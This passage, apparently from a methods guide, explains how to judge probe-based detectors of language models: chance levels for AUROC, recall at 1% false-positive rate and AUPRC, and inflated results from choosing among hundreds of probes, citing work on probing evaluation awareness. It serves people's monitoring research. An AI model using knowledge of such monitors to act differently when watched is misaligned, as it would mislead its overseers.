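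- The chance level. It is 0.5 for AUROC, 0.01 for recall at an FPR of 1%, and close to the prevalence for AUPRC. A value of 0.05 would be very poor for the first, five times chance for the second, and impossible to judge for the third without the prevalence.
- Where the researchers chose the score, layer and threshold, and how many they tried. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) starts from 480 probes, one for each combination of six training sets and 80 layers. In Anthropic's experiment, the best of 1,000 random directions had an AUROC of 95.3%. A probe selected from hundreds of candidates should therefore do better than the best of equally many random directions, and the researchers should measure it again on data that played no part in the selection.
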